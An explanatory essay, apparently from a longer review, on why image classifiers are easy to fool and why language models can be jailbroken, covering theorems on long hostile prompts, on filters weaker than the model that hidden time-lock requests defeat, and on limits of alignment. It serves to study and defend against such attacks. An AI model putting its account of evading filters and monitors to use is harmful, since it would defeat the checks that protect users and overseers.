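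If the strong clue is right with probability p and the classifier's error rate without an attack is δ, the classifier's robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p). When p is 95%, a classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. Raising standard accuracy to 96% limits robust accuracy to 76%, and raising it to 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%. More training data would not change these limits, because the conflict between standard and robust accuracy is part of the task.

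The theorem proves a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness only for one invented task, and only for accuracy on new samples of a familiar kind, which is the most limited form of generalization. On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve standard accuracy when training data was scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it when they used the full training sets.

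### Patterns that people cannot see

Real pictures might also contain many weak clues that an attacker can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They slightly altered a picture of, say, a dog so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". To a person, it still looked like a dog. They then trained a new network on many such pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

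When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. When the labels instead followed a fixed rule, such as labeling all dogs "cats", what people can see in the pictures always pointed to a wrong answer, but the network still reached 43.7%. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

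In the opposite experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to construct pictures that contained mostly the patterns that network relied on. An ordinary network trained on these pictures became fairly robust without adversarial training.

These experiments support the claim that robustness reduces accuracy on real pictures, since a classifier that ignores a useful pattern loses some accuracy. They also help explain why an attack on one network often works on another, because both may have learned the same fragile patterns. But Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial images do not depend on such patterns, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns are useful features at all. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a similar task in which ordinary training finds a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one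 exists, so fragile patterns can be useful without being necessary for accuracy.

If accuracy depends partly on fragile patterns, more accurate networks might be easier to fool. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found this among 18 networks for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. For one kind of attack, the size of the change needed to fool a network was roughly

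0.043 × ln(1 − accuracy) + 0.085

This gives 0.046 for a network with 60% accuracy and 0.016 for one with 80%, so a change about a third as large could fool the more accurate network. At the time, this was direct evidence for the claim that more accurate networks are easier to fool.

### Why rare errors are close

A network can be easy to fool even if it hardly ever makes a mistake. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain this by comparing random noise with chosen changes. Suppose that a classifier has a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, and that noise with standard deviation σ is added to each of a picture's n numbers. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part has standard deviation σ however many dimensions there are. If a share μ of noisy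 copies crosses the boundary, its distance from the original picture is

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, as before. For an error rate of 0.1%, Φ⁻¹(0.001) is −3.09, so the boundary is 3.09σ away.

The noise as a whole has a typical length of σ√n, which is about 55σ for 3,072 numbers. A random change of that length causes an error only once in 1,000 tries, while a chosen change of length 3.09σ, about 18 times shorter, always reaches the boundary. Reducing the error rate helps little, because it would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in three billion to double the distance to 6.18σ.

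Ford and colleagues found that neural networks' nearest errors were mostly about as far away as this formula predicts, even though the networks' boundaries are not flat. A stronger result holds for the noisy pictures themselves. For any classifier with error rate μ in the noise, at least half of those pictures lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case, because any other shape with the same error rate puts errors at least as close to the typical noisy picture.

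In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues had proved a similar limit for an artificial task. A classifier had to tell whether a point was on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. One network made no errors on 20 million random points. An attack that moved only along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. In many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator. Errors covering 1% of the surface therefore extend almost to the equator even if they are all gathered around one pole, which puts them close to nearly every other point.

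These results apply only to classifiers that make some errors. A simpler network that was well suited to the task learned it perfectly from 50 million points and had no adversarial examples. When the same kind of network had only a million training points, it made no errors in 20 million random tests, but an attacker could still find inputs it got wrong. When ordinary training started from a perfect solution, it reduced the average error in the network's numerical scores but made the worst errors larger, and after 1,000 steps adversarial examples had appeared.

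Geometry therefore gives only limited support to the claim that accurate classifiers must be easy to fool. It shows that for some kinds of data, a classifier with even a small error rate must have errors close to most inputs, but it doesn't rule out a classifier with no errors. It is also evidence against the idea that generalization makes classifiers fragile, because in these cases reducing errors is the way to make them robust. Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that classifiers of real images cannot be robust.

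Ford and colleagues also found that adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy and blurred pictures but reduced it under some other conditions. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 85.7% accurate on pictures with the most severe loss of contrast, while an adversarially trained one was 55.3% accurate. Protection against small changes can therefore make a network worse at handling new kinds of data, which matters more to the claim that such protection reduces accuracy than a slight loss on familiar pictures does.

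### Robust classifiers exist when classes are far apart

In the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, an attacker can make a cat's weak clues indistinguishable from a dog's. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues asked whether an attacker could do the same with real pictures. They measured the distance between each picture and the nearest one with a different label. Each picture is a list of numbers from 0 to 1, and the distance between two pictures is the largest difference between corresponding numbers.

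| Collection | Usual limit on an attack | Smallest distance between differently labelled training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the researchers first removed a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy pictures. Distances between test pictures and training pictures were slightly larger. In every dataset, pictures with different labels were more than twice as far apart as an attack could move a picture.

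Yang and colleagues proved that such a gap is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose that any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, define

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible picture in class i) ÷ r

and choose the class with the smallest value. An unaltered picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays the same. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on an attack.

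This classifier shows that accurate classifiers need not be easy to fool when the classes are well separated. But nobody can build it directly, because it would require every possible picture in each class. With only a finite set of examples, the one nearest to a new picture of a dog may well be a picture of a cat. The measured gaps between classes also come from curated collections, and the world may contain dogs that look much more like cats than those in the collections do.

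In practice, the difficulty is getting robustness to generalize to new pictures. An adversarially trained network in their experiments correctly classified about 93% of CIFAR-10 training pictures under attack, but only 43.5% of test pictures. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that generalization is the hard part, and stresses that the amount of training data matters.

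Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a common remedy for over-fitting that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With one method on SVHN, standard accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under attack rose from 54.37% to 62.41%. The networks had therefore not reached a limit where improving one meant reducing the other.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) made a related distinction between altered pictures that still look natural and those that do not. A classifier that mislabels a natural-looking picture has failed to generalize in the ordinary sense, so training on such pictures should make it more accurate. Most adversarial images contain faint patterns that do not occur in natural pictures, and resisting them is a separate problem that need not conflict with accuracy.

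### More data, more parameters and more computation

The negative and positive results are compatible if robust classifiers exist but are harder to learn. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier examples of this. In a simple classification task that Schmidt and colleagues analysed in 2018, robustness requires more training examples than accuracy does. In another task, from Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, the training examples provide enough information to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust, but doing so takes far more computation than finding one that is only accurate.

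The number of parameters (in a neural network, mainly its weights) may matter as well. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that, for a broad class of models and data, fitting noisy examples with a smooth function takes roughly d times as many parameters as merely fitting them, where d is the number of dimensions in the data. A smooth function's output changes slowly as its input changes, which makes it harder to change an image's classification with a small alteration. All three results support the view that making classifiers harder to fool requires more resources but not necessarily a loss of accuracy.

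In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with 6 million to 316 million parameters on different amounts of artificially generated pictures. They then fitted formulas that predict performance from network size and from the amount and quality of the data. Their best network, which used 300 million generated pictures, remains at the top of RobustBench, with a standard accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. A 2018 network that used an early form of adversarial training has 87.14% and 44.04%, so both kinds of accuracy have risen.

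The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 advanced chips. Their best network took a little over 10²¹. Better methods could reduce the number of operations considerably, but more computing power alone will not solve the problem, even for these tiny pictures.

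The predicted limit of 90% seems to apply to people as well as machines. In a small test, people agreed with the original labels of only about 90% of the attacked pictures. The attack had changed the rest so much that their labels no longer fitted. To score perfectly, a classifier would have to give even these pictures their original labels, for example by calling a picture a horse when people no longer see one in it.

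### The remaining loss of accuracy

Developers usually report a robust classifier's standard accuracy, but not how accurate it would have been without the defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 classifiers from RobustBench. Robust classifiers were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the average loss was 17.5 points, or 14.0 for exact design matches alone.

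These averages include many old methods, and one robust ImageNet network was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. However, the comparison may understate the loss of accuracy in some cases, since a robust network may have had more training data or a better training procedure. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is 99.5% accurate, about six points above the most robust ones. Most current methods for making image classifiers robust therefore still reduce accuracy, although Yang and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to expect this to be permanent.

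The trend claim has held up less well. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, lists four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, all tested against the same attack.

| Network | Millions of parameters | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 59% |
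| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 67% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% | 76% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% | 78% |

Among these four networks, the more accurate ones are also harder to fool, which reverses the pattern among the 18 ordinary networks from 2018. Four is a small sample, and the least accurate network had a shorter training schedule. But together with the progress on RobustBench, the results suggest that the earlier trend came from training networks only for accuracy.

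Robust accuracy figures can also be too high. One network's figure on RobustBench fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers used a better attack. Proofs of robustness avoid this problem, but networks with such proofs have so far been less accurate. RobustBench includes a small one that provably classifies 32.24% of test pictures correctly under any attack within the limit, but its standard accuracy is only 44.73%.

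### Features that share neurons

Researchers have recently proposed an explanation of what an attack changes inside a network. Each internal feature, such as one for fur or wheels, is a direction in the space of the neurons' activity. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if these directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlapping features interfere, so activating one slightly changes the apparent strength of others.

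Suppose a "cat" feature overlaps with 100 unrelated features, each of which adds a tenth of its strength to "cat". An ordinary picture strongly activates only a few of these features, so the interference stays small. If an attacker raises each of the 100 by just 0.1, the apparent strength of "cat" rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Many weak molecules can cause errors in a simple model of a T cell in much the same way.

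Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial images. They argue that it would explain why the alterations look like meaningless noise, since an attacker can manipulate many features unrelated to the target. Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it. In their account, correlations in the data influence which features overlap, so networks trained on similar data develop similar weaknesses, and an attack on one can work on another.

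The evidence is strongest for small artificial networks. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a rough measure of features per dimension correlates with vulnerability at about 0.99 and falls after adversarial training. For deep networks, the survey notes that Stevinson and colleagues compared attacks with interference at the output stage but did not identify the features in earlier layers.

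If superposition is a major cause, a network of fixed size that learned more features would have to overlap them more and might become easier to fool. That would be a reason to expect the trend claim to hold among networks of the same size. A larger network would have more room to keep features apart, which would fit Bubeck and Sellke's result about parameters. Neither prediction strictly follows, because a network can also keep its most important features separate and let the rest overlap.

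### Human vision as an existence proof

People recognize objects in fog, in cartoons and from unfamiliar angles, and the alterations that fool an ordinary neural network rarely affect them. Human vision seems to show that a system can generalize broadly and still resist small changes designed to fool it. This evidence is weaker if other small changes would fool people.

Some alterations designed to fool image classifiers also affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that alterations designed to fool many different networks influenced people who saw the pictures only briefly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report an influence on people's judgements. The largest effects come from attacks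 on robust networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that small changes designed with ordinary networks hardly affected what people saw, but changes of the same size designed with some robust networks often made people see a different category.

These results do not mean that people are as easy to fool as machines. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* examined earlier reports that people can guess how a machine will label an adversarial image. Agreement between people and machines fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of pictures and of possible answers. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposes a stricter test, in which a small change to any picture, such as one of bananas, must make a person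 see any category chosen in advance, such as a crocodile. Ambiguous pictures, visual illusions and pictures that only influence quick judgements do not meet this standard, although Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's pictures come closer.

Robust networks have also not simply learned to classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust networks would classify differently, such as one as a lion and the other as a race car. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. Each of the four networks tested agreed with people about half of the time, while a person's answer matched the majority of other participants about 86% of the time.

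Agreement with people had to average 50% because the two networks always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with each person. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to generate the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust networks can therefore withstand small changes to ordinary pictures and still place the boundaries between categories differently from people. An attacker who is free to make larger changes could exploit those differences.

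Training image classifiers to imitate the brain may make them harder to fool. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* describes networks that learned to classify pictures while also matching activity recorded from human visual areas. These networks became more robust to adversarial attacks, and the improvement was greater when they matched areas at later stages of visual processing.

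Human vision is strong evidence that a system can generalize broadly without the extreme fragility of ordinary classifiers. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody has proved a limit on how much small changes to an image can mislead people. An attacker who knows a network's weights can also calculate how each pixel affects its answer, but cannot do this for a person, so people may seem robust partly because they are hard to attack. People can also be manipulated through language, without any change to what they see. So can language models, and the text that gives them their task can also contain the attack.

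## Whether a model that learns from its prompt can refuse a hostile one

A language model takes its task from the prompt, so a hostile prompt can change the task itself, not just slightly distort the input while preserving its meaning. The ability that lets a model learn grammar correction from three examples might also let it learn bad behaviour from a page of bad text. Some researchers have tried to prove that a model that can do one can also do the other, starting from a theory of how models learn from prompts.

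### Learning from a prompt as inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggested that in-context learning arises because working out what kind of text something is makes it easier to predict how it continues. In short biographies, for example, a nationality often follows a name. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". On this account, the examples only indicated which of the many patterns in GPT-3's training text applied, and taught it nothing about Curie.

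Xie and colleagues call such a hidden pattern a concept and treat learning from a prompt as Bayesian inference about the concept. Each concept has a prior, which is its probability before the prompt begins. To compare concepts A and B, take the odds of A against B and multiply them, for each sentence in the prompt, by how many times likelier that sentence is under A than under B. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

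log odds after the prompt = log odds before it + evidence from sentence 1 + evidence from sentence 2 + …

With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the nat. A sentence is one nat of evidence for A if it is about 2.7 times as likely under A as under B.

Xie and colleagues proved that a model identifies the right concept as the number of examples grows, provided that the concepts are distinct enough. A bare list of unrelated people and their nationalities is unlike most of what a model has read, and the evidence in each example has to outweigh the error this mismatch introduces. The proof covers only an artificial language with a simple structure, although small networks trained on such a language did learn from prompts.

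Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether a similar sum predicts the behaviour of real models. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts with up to 128 examples of how a certain character answers questions, and measured how likely the next answer was to fit the character. The probability hardly changed at first, then rose quickly and levelled off. Each further example added less evidence than the one before, so their formula, in slightly simplified notation, is

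log odds = b + gNᵏ

where N is the number of examples, b is the log of the prior odds, g is a constant and k is less than 1. Its predictions for data not used in the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Two other models, also with under 10 billion weights, gave similar results.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fitted a related formula to seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The formula fitted well, but so did others not based on Bayesian inference. The theory therefore describes well how models respond to longer prompts, but it may be wrong about what happens inside them.

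### How a long enough prompt overcomes a small prior

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied the same reasoning to bad behaviour. They write the probability that a model gives to any text as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the prior of the bad component. The theorem assumes that α is above zero, that P₋ goes on behaving badly whatever the prompt, and that each sentence typical of P₋ supplies on average more than β nats of evidence for it. Under these assumptions, there is always a prompt that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋. The number of sentences needed is at most about

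(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

where ε is the remaining difference in average behaviour, on a scale from −1 to +1.

Suppose the bad component has a prior of one in a million and each sentence supplies one nat. The log odds start at −13.8. For the bad component to have a probability of 99%, the odds must be 99 to 1, and the logarithm of 99 is 4.6. The prompt therefore has to supply 18.4 nats, which takes 19 sentences. If better training cuts the prior to one in a trillion, the log odds start at −27.6 and the prompt needs 33 sentences. (The general formula is slightly more cautious and gives 20 and 34 when ε is 0.01.)

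| Sentences in the prompt | Probability of the bad component, prior of one in a million | The same, prior of one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000000001% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.000002% |
| 14 | 55% | 0.0001% |
| 19 | 99.4% | 0.02% |
| 28 | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 33 | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

Making the behaviour a million times rarer adds only 14 sentences to the prompt an attacker needs, because each added sentence multiplies the odds of the behaviour by about the same factor. The table also shows why ordinary testing can be misleading. With a prior of one in a trillion, a tester who sampled a billion responses to neutral prompts would almost certainly not see the behaviour.

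Real sentences may supply much more than one nat. For two behaviours in Llama models, one of which was being disagreeable, Wolf and colleagues estimated that ln(1/α) was between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. Dividing the first by the second gives between one and six sentences to reach even odds. In one experiment, a chat version of Llama 2 gave way after about three, close to what the theory predicted from the early part of the same curve. The estimates are rough because nobody can extract the two components from a model, so the researchers used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly in place of P₋. Disagreeable remarks are also a milder failing than help with a weapon, and developers train against them much less.

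The paper extends the theorem to three common safeguards, and each of them lengthens the prompt without making the model safe.

- If the developer places an instruction to behave well before the user's text, the attacker's text must grow in proportion to the length of that instruction.
- In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more in total.
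- If a program draws 100 responses and releases only the best, the attacker needs another ln 100, or 4.6, nats.

Safety training may make hostile text more effective. Wolf and colleagues found that β, the evidence per sentence, was about five times larger in the chat model than in the version without safety training. If safety training cut the prior from one in a hundred to one in a million but raised the evidence per sentence from one nat to five, the prompt needed to reach 99% would fall from ten sentences to four. Wolf and colleagues leave the effect of safety training as a conjecture, and two behaviours in one family of models are not much evidence for it.

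### Useful tasks need the same evidence

The calculation is the same whether or not the behaviour is bad. If P₋ stood for "answer in rhyming couplets" and P₊ for everything else, 19 sentences at one nat each would still overcome a prior of one in a million. Wolf and colleagues built their proof on an earlier one about how models learn ordinary tasks from examples. Bigelow and colleagues found the same kind of curve for a harmless task, labelling financial news as positive, neutral or negative after the researchers had swapped the labels' meanings.

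This is the best theoretical support for the claim that making a model less manipulable also makes it less general. If a developer made every sentence of a prompt count half as much, a hostile prompt would need 37 sentences instead of 19, but a useful set of examples for an equally unlikely task would also need 37.

Wolf and colleagues hoped that developers could avoid the problem by intervening in a model's internal activity while it runs. One such method, activation steering, adds a fixed pattern to that activity to encourage or discourage a behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues found that, at moderate strengths, steering shifts the log odds by a constant amount, as changing the prior would. Steering therefore changes how many examples the model needs before its behaviour switches, but enough examples still overcome it.

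A defence could avoid the tradeoff only by treating evidence for harmful behaviour differently from evidence for useful tasks. The theorem does not rule this out, because it takes β as given and does not cover how training could change it.

### When the theorem does not apply

Wolf and colleagues summarise their result as covering any behaviour that a model has a finite probability of showing, but their theorem also requires the behaviour to come from a lasting character within the model. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of writing something bad in each sentence, whatever came before, no prompt could raise that chance, and the probability of ten bad sentences in a row would be one in 10⁶⁰. If a model instead had a bad character with a prior of one in a million, the probability would be about one in a million, because the character stays once it appears. The theorem applies only to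 the second model. The assumption is plausible for current models, since the "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o looks like a lasting character of this kind, but it depends on how those models learned and could be false of others.

The theorem would also fail if the prior were exactly zero, because no amount of evidence can raise the odds of something impossible. Xie and colleagues make the same point about useful tasks, saying that a model cannot infer one if the prompt has zero probability under the relevant concept. Language models normally give every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so a true zero would have to come from outside the network, for example from a program that blocks certain outputs. But the theorem could fail even if every forbidden word remained possible, because a tiny probability for each word of a bad answer does not amount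 to a lasting bad character.

Each added sentence could also supply less evidence than the last. If total evidence grew with the square root of the prompt's length, in line with Bigelow's finding that later examples add less, the attacker would need 339 sentences to supply the 18.4 nats in the earlier example, and 1,039 to supply the 32.2 nats needed for a prior of one in a trillion. The attacker would still succeed eventually. But if hostile text could never supply more than ten nats in total, the attacker could never do better than the ten-sentence row of the table. Cutting the prior would then be a real defence, because it would lower that limit from 2.2% to 0.000002%.

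Training might achieve such a limit by changing what hostile text is evidence for. In the theorem, each component produces the whole text, including the attacker's part. But a chat has two writers, and a hostile user can talk to a well-behaved assistant. If a model has learned from many conversations in which users write terrible things and the assistant stays polite, terrible text from a user is weak evidence of how the assistant will behave, and β for that text could be close to zero. The model could still learn harmless tasks from users. Liu and colleagues found that the source of a text already affects Grok 4.1 and Gemini to different degrees.

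Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, to see whether safety training changes how a model weighs evidence. The training made unsafe behaviour less likely before the model saw any examples of it. But the model still picked up the behaviour from examples, and with enough of them its probability was similar in both versions. In very small models trained on artificial text, a lot of further training did suppress the unwanted behaviour even after many examples, and larger models needed more of it. The result for Llama may therefore reflect how little of its training went into safety. It also comes from a single 2024 model, and later training methods may work differently.

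Limiting the length of prompts offers limited protection. If a developer allows 100 sentences, and each adds one nat of evidence for the bad component, keeping that component's probability below 1% requires a prior of less than about one in 10⁴⁵. At 20 nats per sentence, the highest value that Wolf and colleagues estimated, the same prior would protect against only five sentences. A strict length limit would also rule out long documents, which are among the most useful things to give a model.

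Finally, a prompt can exist without anyone being able to find it. The proof draws the prompt from P₋, which an attacker cannot access. But an attacker does not need to find one exact string, because Wolf and colleagues also proved that most sufficiently long texts from P₋ will work if the evidence does not vary too much. They also found that an approximation to P₋ was good enough for Llama 2. Neither result establishes how much effort an attacker would need against a model whose developers have trained it on earlier attacks.

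*Blink of an eye* (2025) develops a separate theory of generative models and reaches the same condition for a jailbreak, that the text so far must be much more probable under the unaligned component than under the aligned one. In the first example above, it must be about 99 million times more probable. According to the paper, this condition helps explain why monitors that flag improbable text can catch jailbreaks. A good enough judge of the prompt might therefore notice the attack before the model responds.

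### Abilities that reach further than safety training

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers two explanations for why models fail to refuse. The first is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a form in which it never learned to refuse it, because its abilities generalize to the new form but its refusals do not. The second is that training a model to be helpful and follow instructions conflicts with training it to refuse.

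In Wolf's theorem, a model follows a hostile prompt because it learns from its prompt, and the same calculation applies whether the behavior it learns is good or bad. Wei and colleagues instead attribute the failure to mismatched generalization, in which the model's ability to refuse has not generalized far enough. If so, more general refusals would make the model safer without weakening its other abilities. Arora's result for Llama is compatible with both explanations.

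Wei and colleagues studied models that are now several generations old, so the specific failures they found are weak evidence about current systems. Their practical conclusion, that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, has held up better. Otherwise, they argued, the model will understand some inputs that the safeguard does not. Cryptographers have since proved a version of this claim for filters.

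### Filters that are weaker than the model

A filter is a separate program that checks prompts before they reach a model, or responses before they reach the user. Developers want filters to be fast and cheap, so a filter usually has much less computing power than the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a filter can always catch harmful prompts while accepting nearly all innocent ones. The second requirement is needed because a filter could otherwise succeed by rejecting everything.

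Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. In the classic version, opening the message means squaring a number t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. Extra computers do not help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. But the puzzle's maker can take a shortcut, because they know the two prime numbers whose product is n. If t is a billion, the maker needs a few thousand multiplications and everyone else needs a billion. The cryptographic assumption is that nobody without the primes can do much better.

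Suppose someone locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model with time for a billion squarings can recover the request and obey it, but a filter with time for only a million can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. Ball and colleagues proved that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, some model and some source of harmful prompts will defeat every filter that runs much faster than the model.

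| What the filter does | Assumption | Which filters fail |
|---|---|---|
| Checks prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any filter much faster than the model |
| Checks prompts when attacker and model share a secret key | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Any efficient filter, even a slow one |
| Checks prompts when the model has a public key | Public-key encryption is secure | Any efficient filter, even one that knows the public key |
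| Checks responses | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model |
| Rewrites prompts | Text can carry a watermark that survives the rewriting | Any efficient filter limited to the edits that the watermark survives |

"Efficient" here means that running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which covers nearly every program anyone could use.

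These theorems cover every filter design within the limits, so a developer cannot get around them with a cleverer classifier. But they prove only that a model exists for which the filters fail. In the main proof, that model tries to unlock a hidden message in every prompt it receives. An ordinary model does not do this, and if an attacker had to explain the procedure in the prompt, a filter could look for the explanation. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but note that strange theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks.

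The result for responses depends even more on its definitions. The proof constructs both a model and a standard of harm, under which a response counts as harmful because of a message locked inside it. The theorem does not apply if a program can recognise harm from the response itself, as it often can with instructions for making a weapon. It is more relevant to something like a long business plan whose bad consequences nobody can foresee.

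The proofs don't rule out several kinds of defence. A developer can use a filter as powerful as the model, but must then make the filter trustworthy and pay for it. A filter can also examine the model's internal activity, where a request might be visible once the model has decoded it. The developer can train the model itself to refuse a hostile request once it has understood it. Finally, the developer can restrict prompts so tightly that they can't hide a puzzle. A choice from a menu of 50 requests carries fewer than six bits of information, which is far too little to hide one, but a system that accepts only 50 requests loses most of its generality.

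Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. They proved a narrower claim, that no filter much weaker than the model is guaranteed to work regardless of how the model behaves. The result is a good reason not to rely on a filter that uses little compute around an untrusted model. It does not show that a general model must be open to manipulation, because the model itself could refuse everything the filter misses.

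### An argument from Gödel

Vassilev (2025), first author on the US government terminology cited earlier, makes the much stronger claim in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that, for any safety policy, some harmful prompts will evade it. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any fixed set of mathematical rules that is consistent and powerful enough leaves some true statements unproved.

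The proof uses a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that concerns how far a text can be compressed. A short program can print a million zeros, but for most strings of a million digits, the shortest program is about as long as the string. Gregory Chaitin showed that a fixed set of rules cannot prove that a particular string lacks a shorter program if the string is much more complex than the rules. Vassilev applies this result to the set of prompts that a policy blocks. For some blocked prompt, every program that outputs it is longer than a certain length, but the checker cannot prove this.

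That statement is about how compressible the prompt is, and a filter can block a prompt without determining its compressibility. By definition, x is in the set of prompts that the policy blocks. A policy that blocks every prompt shows that the conclusion does not follow. It satisfies the conditions of the theorem, so there are true statements about the compressibility of its blocked prompts that no checker can prove, but no prompt gets past it.

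Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for prompts of limited length. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement that the checker fails to prove is false, so the failure is not a weakness. Vassilev argues more persuasively, though informally, that language is too ambiguous for a finite list of rules to catch every way of expressing a harmful request. But this is an argument against lists of rules, and a model that understands language doesn't have to rely on one. Vassilev's practical advice to keep searching for new harmful prompts and updating the safeguards is sensible whether or not the theorem holds.

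### Alignment that only changes probabilities

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) study training that makes some outputs rarer without making any of them impossible. They call it support-preserving, because the "support" of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. Their first theorem is that any harmful output that was possible before such training remains possible afterwards. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a positive probability multiplied by a positive number, however small, is never zero.

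They then add a filter that can query the model only a limited number of times for each prompt, and argue that some harm always gets through. How much this matters depends on how much harm gets through. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's responses to some prompt are harmful, and that a perfect judge picks the safest of 16. The chance that all 16 are harmful is one in 10⁴⁸, which is too small to matter in practice. To show that more harm gets through, they assume that harm is hard for the filter to recognise, much as Ball and colleagues do. Their claim also holds only if the filter must release one of the model's responses. A filter that replaced every response with a refusal would let no harm through, though it would be useless.

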